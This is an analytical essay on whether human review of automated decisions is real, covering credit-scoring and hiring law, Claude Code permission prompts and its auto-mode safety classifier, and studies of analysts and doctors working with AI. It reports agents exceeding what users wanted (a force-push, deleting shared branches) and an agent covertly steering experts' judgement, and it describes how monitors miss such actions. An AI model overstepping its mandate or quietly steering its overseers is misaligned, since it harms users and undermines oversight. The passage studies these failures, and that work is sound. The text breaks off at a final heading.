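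This difficulty is mostly practical. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and notes that American law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses them. Agencies would then have to explain some scores that hardly affected the outcome, but that seems a minor drawback compared with leaving a rejected applicant without anyone who can explain the rejection.

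German courts disagreed about how far the ruling goes. The Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart held that creating a score is profiling but not an automated decision, because SCHUFA's customer decides on the contract. According to Willecke (2026) in *IT Data Protection Update Germany*, the court expressly departed from two rulings by the Higher Regional Court of Dresden. A Nuremberg court took a middle position in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), holding that a score counts as an automated decision only if it actually determines what SCHUFA's customer does, and that possible influence isn't enough.

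Part of the disagreement is about who has to prove how much weight a bank officer gave to a score. Applicants rarely can, because they can't see how the bank made its decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) therefore presumed that a business that pays for SCHUFA's scores relies on them decisively, unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption is plausible because businesses seldom pay for information they ignore, but a bank can pay for a score and still give it little weight.

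On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside judgments in four SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that people can demand details of how SCHUFA calculated their score if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score. The court also specified what claimants must set out, Schebitz (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*.

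The rulings attracted little attention because SCHUFA is replacing its old scoring model anyway. But in her commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Beata Hubrig (2026) argues that they set a dangerous course. Her worry seems justified to the extent that applicants must now describe a bank's internal practice before they can learn anything about their score.

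The woman in the original case eventually won in November 2025, when the Wiesbaden court ordered SCHUFA to explain her score, seven years after she complained to the regulator. The Court of Justice had already ruled for an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month. She had failed an automated credit check although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). After that ruling, the Wiesbaden court held that people must be able to understand which of their data influenced the result, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

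An explanation comes after the refusal, so it doesn't give anyone a say before the lender decides, but it can help an applicant find a wrong entry and apply again. Austria's regulator went further in September 2025 and prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating a complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

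Companies can respond by giving reviewers a larger role in decisions or by improving the paperwork. Willecke advises them to ensure that a score "demonstrably" serves as only one factor among several. A bank could follow that advice by having officers weigh income and savings against the score. It could also add two boxes to a form and have the officer tick them after the score has determined the outcome, but the review would then be nominal again.

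### Britain: a real review for some candidates

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Regulators had previously said this in guidance, and it is now law.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, the ICO, the British regulator, considers human involvement meaningful only if the reviewer has real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it is right is not meaningfully involved.

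Most employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The evidence often suggested otherwise, since managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom of the list.

In the ICO's illustration, software labels candidates green, amber or red, and the manager has been trained to review them all. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and could have opened every file.

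Human involvement therefore has to be real for each candidate, and an average review time can hide cases where it isn't. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and two seconds on each of the other 180. The average is about a minute per candidate, which sounds acceptable for a first sift. But the ten-minute reviews all went to candidates the software had already placed near the top, while good candidates it had wrongly marked red, who most needed a reviewer to notice the mistake, got two seconds each.

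The ICO also rejects the argument that experts took part in a decision by choosing the software's criteria. They chose the criteria long before anyone applied, so they could not have changed a particular person's outcome. Retuning the criteria, like the hypothetical bank's monthly log check, may help later applicants.

An employer may either involve a human meaningfully in every decision or let the software decide and apply the safeguards for automated decisions. In a survey cited by the ICO, 37 percent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. An employer that does this, tells candidates and lets them contest the result may treat them better than one whose managers approve the software's rejections without reviewing them.

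This option also gives companies less reason to pretend that a human reviews their decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving in a similar direction by turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that the proposal would let a company decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. However, some people would lose a reviewer who was doing the job properly.

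### What the Dutch and EU regulators look for

The Dutch draft advises organisations to let reviewers consider facts that the software doesn't have and, where necessary, contact the person concerned. In one example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like fraud. If reviewers aren't free to decide which information matters, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks the decision may still count as solely automated.

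The draft also covers workload, timing, authority, training and testing. It describes an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers and software designers not to favour policyholders too often. Those reviewers could have all the information they need and still be under pressure not to use it.

The draft does not assume that more human judgement is always better. Reviewers have their own biases, and a company may have good reasons to stop them from considering some kinds of data. The draft also warns that organisations can focus so much on the review that they overlook whether the decision itself is ethical.

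The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, sets a higher standard. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The paper doesn't interpret the law, so a company can't lose a case merely by falling short of these definitions.

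A reviewer who is present and well-intentioned can still fail this standard. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, whose 2020 algorithm lowered about 40 percent of students' grades below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The definitions may be too strict in one respect, because even an attentive reviewer can't improve any decisions in a month when the software makes no mistakes. Baum and Laux would still count that reviewer's readiness as oversight. A fairer definition would cover only the decisions that could be improved, but someone would again have to find out which those were.

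The EDPS also recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is acting alone and put effective oversight in place. This resembles Bayreuth's presumption about credit scores and has the same advantage, since the organisation can inspect its own practice far more easily than an outsider can.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people responsible for it should be able to monitor the system, detect problems, interpret its results, intervene and stop it.

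In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that this kind of oversight presumes almost superhuman abilities. They fear it will become an empty shell where people have to watch systems they don't fully understand. The objection is partly about staffing, because even when a stop button and a clear display make refusal possible, a company can still assign one tired employee to watch five screens.

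Article 14 does not yet apply. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but on 7 May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to delay it. The new dates, which Friederike Wilde-Detmering summarises in *IT Data Protection Update Germany*, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Software that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants would normally fall under the earlier date. Until then, people in the EU who face such software must rely mainly on Article 22.

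### Which tests a passive reviewer could pass

A reviewer who never changes an outcome may be careless, may be unable to change it, or may agree with the software's results because they are good. The table compares the factors that count under each test and shows whether such a reviewer could pass it.

| Test | Authority | Information | Time | Results | Could someone who changes nothing pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
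| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Not directly | Contact with the driver | Not directly | Examples would have helped | Yes, after interviewing each driver |
| SCHUFA ruling | No | No | No | How far outcomes follow the score | Hardly, if the software's output is a score |
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO applies it | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through the number of applications | No | Yes, after considering each candidate |
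| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Testing and monitoring | Yes, after weighing each case |
| EDPS definitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better decisions | No |
| AI Act Article 14 | Power to intervene and stop | Ability to interpret results | No minimum | No | Yes |

Having a human involved is not enough to pass any of the tests, so the bank's loan officer, who clicked after the letter had gone out, should fail them all. The British and Dutch tests come closest to distinguishing a careful reviewer who agrees with the system from a careless one who just clicks. But they depend on what happened during the review, which outsiders rarely see.

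The SCHUFA test avoids this problem because it is based on how the score affects the outcome. But it can also apply to the decisions of a careful officer who studies every file and nearly always ends up agreeing with the score. That officer's bank may reasonably feel that honest work doesn't count under the test.

When someone has been refused a loan or lost their livelihood, a court usually does more harm by accepting a rubber stamp as a real review than by treating a careful review as automated. Accepting the rubber stamp takes away the protection of Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions, along with the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and it leaves the company no reason to improve the review. Under the opposite mistake, the company needs one of Article 22's exceptions and must explain its decisions and let people contest them. If no exception fits, it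 may have to change or abandon a system that worked well. This difference is a good argument for making the company prove that its reviewers do more than sign off.

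## Claude Code: permission prompts that users click through

Unlike Uber's reviewers and the banks that buy SCHUFA's scores, who decide about other people, programmers who use coding agents approve actions on their own computers, so they have an obvious reason to stop a harmful one. When the software asks for permission, it runs the command only if they approve. Yet in a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers approved 86 percent of the clearly dangerous commands.

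### What the prompt shows and what a yes permits

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and go online. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most popular agent among the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). An agent's command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reading the code afterwards is not enough.

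In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. The example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and four possible answers:

| Answer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once |
| Yes, and don't ask again | The command runs, and similar ones run without a prompt in that project from then on |
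| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and software takes over the reviewing |
| No | The command does not run, and the agent stops |

A standing approval for file edits ends with the session, but one for a command has no end date.

Users can attach a comment when they approve or reject a single action. If they reject it, the agent takes the comment as the reason and continues working. If they approve it, the agent receives the comment only after the action has run, so a developer who types "yes, but only in the test folder" has approved the command unconditionally.

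The command doesn't run unless the user approves it, and there is no deadline. The effect of refusal is therefore close to 1 for that command, but it may be lower for the result the user wanted to avoid, because the agent can try to reach it with a different command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that tools let users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

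A short command can also reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the 290 reports it analyses, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision.

### 97 percent of prompts, 61 percent of plans

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work, which is 13 times the rejection rate for single actions.

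Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts. Refusals fell from 7 percent to 3 percent in less than five months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the mix of users and tasks may have changed.

Many people had also arranged to see fewer prompts, so a command might run on approval they had given months earlier. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. About 62 percent had clicked "don't ask again"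 for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Like the Polish and Spanish override rates, the 97 percent figure does not measure how many errors people catch. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and developers may refuse a harmless command because they prefer another approach.

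### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic got around this problem with a seeded error, a known wrong case placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen was different, so approving it did no damage.

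Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused a planted command, a detection rate of 13.6 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The method works because the researchers know in advance which command is wrong and how many people will see one, so they don't have to estimate how often the agent errs. If one real prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, they would need to review about a million prompts to find as many cases, and would still have to decide which commands were dangerous. However, the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Anthropic's article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

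*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which people supervised agents whose finished work contained planted defects that gave no warning. Participants resolved 27.8 percent of the defects in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second. In 65 of the 71 cases they had done more than the mandatory check, so many of the failures came from people who had looked at the work and still missed the problem or failed to fix it.

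### Why people stop reading

The drop from 17 to 5 percent looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times and finding it nearly always harmless. In a brain-imaging experiment cited in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell as people repeatedly saw the same security warnings. Attention recovered after a break, and changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline.

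Of the 107 developers who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One developer in the interviews complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Nearly half of the survey respondents believed they read requests carefully. Anthropic studied different people, but its result suggests that some of these respondents overestimated how carefully they read.

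Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have learned to ignore warnings elsewhere and brought the habit with them. Others may have read the command and not understood it. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because unless the vendor randomized when the planted command appeared, the testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the fastest clickers.

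Developers may click through permission prompts without being lazy or careless about their files. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a developer has to read for about 28 hours to find one, and few people would keep that up.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careful code review didn't reliably carry over to approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often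 approved actions without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others.

### What an automated check caught

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the riskier actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version, in which file reads and edits inside the project skip the check. For other actions, a fast filter that leans towards blocking decides first, and the model reasons about the action only if the filter flags it. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

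Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two reviewers caught the danger, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers were of little use as a backup to auto mode. They refused about 15 percent of the commands it blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they were less likely to refuse when a backup was needed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

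In tests that Anthropic reported in March, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only about nine misses, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Auto mode can therefore create its own kind of formal approval by treating a vague instruction as permission for something the user never considered.

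*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, particularly because file edits escaped the check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the planted commands.

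### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

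We can't tell from these percentages which mode causes more harm per session, because Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. For example, if they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the manual group would have about six seriously harmful sessions and the auto mode group about seven.

Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen Manual for riskier work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". If developers follow that advice, manual sessions will involve live databases more often and so include more serious accidents, even if both modes are equally safe.

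The study with planted commands is better evidence, because people and software judged the same commands. Its main limitation is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone paid to complete a task in a test environment has little to lose from a deleted folder and may assume, correctly, that nothing bad can happen. A developer with years of work on the machine would probably be more careful. But people who know they're being evaluated are often more careful than usual.

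Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers leave it running longer. The company also designed the comparison and built the product that won. These are reasons for another group to repeat the study, but a bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent.

### Fewer prompts, or better ones

Anthropic has largely replaced the prompts with auto mode, which it made the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and later for other users. The case for this change is strong if people would otherwise click yes to nearly everything. An unread prompt interrupts the work and catches few problems, yet the formal approval makes the user look responsible for the result.

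The other option is to keep asking people, but less often and about things they will examine. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. When that limit was 25, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through if the system asked about every action, and 42 percent got through if it asked about 64 percent of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that asking less often can be safer.

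Anthropic's figures suggest that asking less often is not enough. Even if shorter sessions kept every tester at the early rate, testers would catch only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Asking people only about commands that software has flagged could also fail. If auto mode had passed its 937 blocked commands to the testers and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137 and let 800 run. A clear warning would presumably have made them more careful, but the effect would have had to be very large.

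Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested similar permission prompts with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically, and people were prompted only about the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. That group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, so fewer prompts brought no visible improvement.

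Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, which is encouraging for prompts in general. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. One action was permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and 65 percent of the participants who were asked about every action refused it. But more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had little chance to get used to harmless requests. The tasks were also much easier to understand than shell commands. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most.

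Plans may get more attention because they come less often and describe the work in ordinary language. Most agents in commercial use instead ask about a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case where users get the least information. Like any override rate, the 39 percent rejection rate for plans does not show why users reject them. They may mainly want a different feature or a simpler design. To find out whether users notice danger, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan.

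Reviewing a plan, however carefully, can't catch actions the plan leaves out. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, which the user may not have intended. A plan to remove old branches would have looked fine, so the command itself still has to be checked. Current evidence suggests that software does this better than a person who has already answered dozens of prompts.

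People are still better placed than software to say what they want. Only the user can say whether they meant the shared copies, and 57 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. It is probably best for software to check each command for danger and for the agent to ask the user what they intend.

Some developers already supervise by watching instead of approving. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic sees this as active monitoring, and it may work well when the agent spends ten minutes on a wrong approach.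 It is much less useful when a command deletes a folder in a fraction of a second, because the user can't react in time.

### When Anthropic still wants a person to look

Anthropic says "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself" for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it had warned that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of such changes.

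This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people missed 86 percent of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if the reviewer is much more careful than the testers were. Switching to Manual mode brings the prompts back but doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. A developer who approves 60 routine commands before the one that changes the live database may no longer be paying enough attention to notice a mistake.

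Teams can make Claude Code's prompts more selective by writing a rule that the agent must always ask before certain actions, such as a production deployment. The rule applies even in auto mode, so developers would work uninterrupted except for a few important prompts. This is close to what 65 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted, which was a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic's study did not test prompts that rare, so it doesn't show how many bad deployments developers would catch this way.

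## Two experiments: analysts steered by an agent and doctors with a failing AI

Programmers who click through permission prompts usually want to get back to their work. Two experiments published in October and November 2026 studied people whose only task was to make a judgement. Analysts worked on data with a coding agent, and doctors listened to heart sounds with advice from an AI. Both groups could reject any suggestion, and their answers were final. The analysts still adopted the agent's preference most of the time, and the doctors became less accurate as the AI failed.

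### Five decisions and a coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 percent.

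The analysts worked with Claude Code for roughly an hour and had five decisions to make. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels, adjusted for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
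| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the two options can give different results. For example, a service that helps many small farms looks good if every farm counts equally, but if farms are weighted by production, the largest ones dominate the estimate.

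For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's German article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing", 2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

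On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time.

### What the coin flip rules out

Without the coin, 86 percent agreement would be weak evidence that the agent steered the analysts. Analysts and agents learn from much the same textbooks, so they may independently prefer the same method. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. An analyst who agreed with that agent might have made the same choices alone.

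Assigning agents by coin flip rules out this explanation. Suppose 100 analysts ignore the agent, and 80 of them prefer yield per hectare. About 40 of those 80 would get an agent that shares their preference, as would about 10 of the other 20. Agreement would be about 50 percent, whatever the split of opinion. Agreement well above that must come from the agent's influence.

The agent's influence is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the other one. With 86 percent agreement, this is about 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points, which is the effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If no analyst chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, the coin in effect determined 72 of every 100 decisions, and the analysts made the other 28 independently, matching the agent in half of them. A German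 court assessing how strongly a bank relies on a credit score has no such experiment to consult.

Forming an opinion first gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The 60 percent figure probably rests on few cases, because the agent stated its preference first in 77 percent of the 200 decisions. That leaves about 46 in which the analyst could have taken a position first, and the agent would have disagreed in only about half of those.

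### How four choices can settle the fifth

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. The side it took shifted the analysts' choice by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5 percent. With one recommendation per analyst, the trial was too small to tell a moderate effect from none.

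But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the sides the coin had assigned, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation.

Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6 percent but yield per operating cost by only 1 percent. It then clears the board's threshold if the analyst has accepted the first measure, but not if they have accepted the second. In either case the analyst can write the recommendation freely and honestly, but the result leaves them little to decide. They could go back and change the measure, but nothing in the result would prompt them to. A colleague checking the report for errors would find none, so they wouldn't object either.

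### Whose recommendation was it?

More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. None of the analysts guessed that someone had assigned the agent its preferences.

The 15 percent looks worse than it is, because someone asked why they used difference-in-differences will naturally give the statistical reason and leave out who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. But a manager who reads such an explanation can't tell that the argument came from the software, and may count the analyst's signature as a second, independent opinion.

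People overlooked this kind of influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

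### When going along is reasonable

Both options were defensible, so no analyst made a mistake by following the agent on any one decision. The trial has no detection rate because the agent made no wrong proposals to detect. It also can't distinguish analysts who were persuaded by a good argument from those who just went along.

The agent was useful too. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55 percent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the agent may account for only part of the difference, but the difference is large. An analyst who has watched the agent write sound code has some reason to trust it, much as a boss may sensibly leave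 real authority with a better-informed subordinate.

That trust can go too far, because skill at coding doesn't help an agent decide whether a cooperative should care more about its small farms or its total output. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39 percent of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's influence also makes teams that use the same model more likely to make the same choices. If teams working without an agent split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions, two teams would match on all four one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time. If both used agents with the same preferences and followed them 86 percent of the time, they would match on all four about a third of the time. Anyone comparing their reports might take the agreement as confirmation, even though both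 teams had been following the same model's advice.

### How far the trial carries

An agent in ordinary use has preferences, as the 91 percent figure shows, but it isn't usually told to argue for them. The 86 percent figure may therefore overstate how far people follow a normal agent. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. More experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 could easily be too small to detect a modest benefit.

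Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. She suspects that people are harder to sway when they care about the result or when the agent pushes against their own biases. This seems likely, since an analyst who had spent a career defending one method would presumably be harder to talk out of it.

The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, so a late plan offers less protection. But the delay seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, and the researchers also reported the registered tests that gave weak results.

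Expertise may help more when a task has answers that can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's output, accepting that they would finish less.

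### Heart sounds and an AI that stopped working

Heart sounds do have right answers, so an experiment can measure whether people reject wrong advice about them. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people whom they call physicians. Eleven were experienced doctors, 19 were residents and 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal and could replay each one as often as they liked.

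The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier testing, but they had edited its answers by hand so that it became less reliable with each set of ten recordings and was always wrong in the last ten. The sound wave shown on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had broken.

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
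|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81.45% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Above 60%, below their unaided level |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Above 50%, below their unaided level |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58.33%, below their unaided level |

Half the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, and the unaided level comes from those first answers. That level did not decline significantly over the four stages. From the second stage on, the participants did better than the AI but worse than people without it.

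In the last stage, every AI answer was wrong and only two answers were possible, so participants were right exactly when they rejected the AI's answer. The 58.33 percent accuracy is therefore also a detection rate. It is far above the 13.6 percent among Anthropic's testers, but random guessing would have given 50 percent.

After the experiment, six of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

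### Why one disagreement isn't enough

Deferring to the AI was sensible at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time without help and believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.2) ÷ (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 0.86

A doctor who has only this one case to go on should change their answer. But the doctor should expect to disagree with a 96 percent accurate AI on only about two recordings in ten. In the last stage, the doctor would disagree on about eight in ten. If the AI were still 96 percent accurate, that would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tries, so by then the doctor should conclude that the AI has failed.

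Most participants didn't draw that conclusion. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's advice, confidence in their own answers had dropped by the third stage, although their accuracy had not. Trust in the AI didn't drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

A hospital could see the pattern more easily than a doctor with perhaps ten doubtful cases, because it has thousands and can check whether the share of abnormal results has suddenly changed. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers do this sort of monitoring rather than leave it all to doctors treating patients under time pressure.

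### Asking the doctor first

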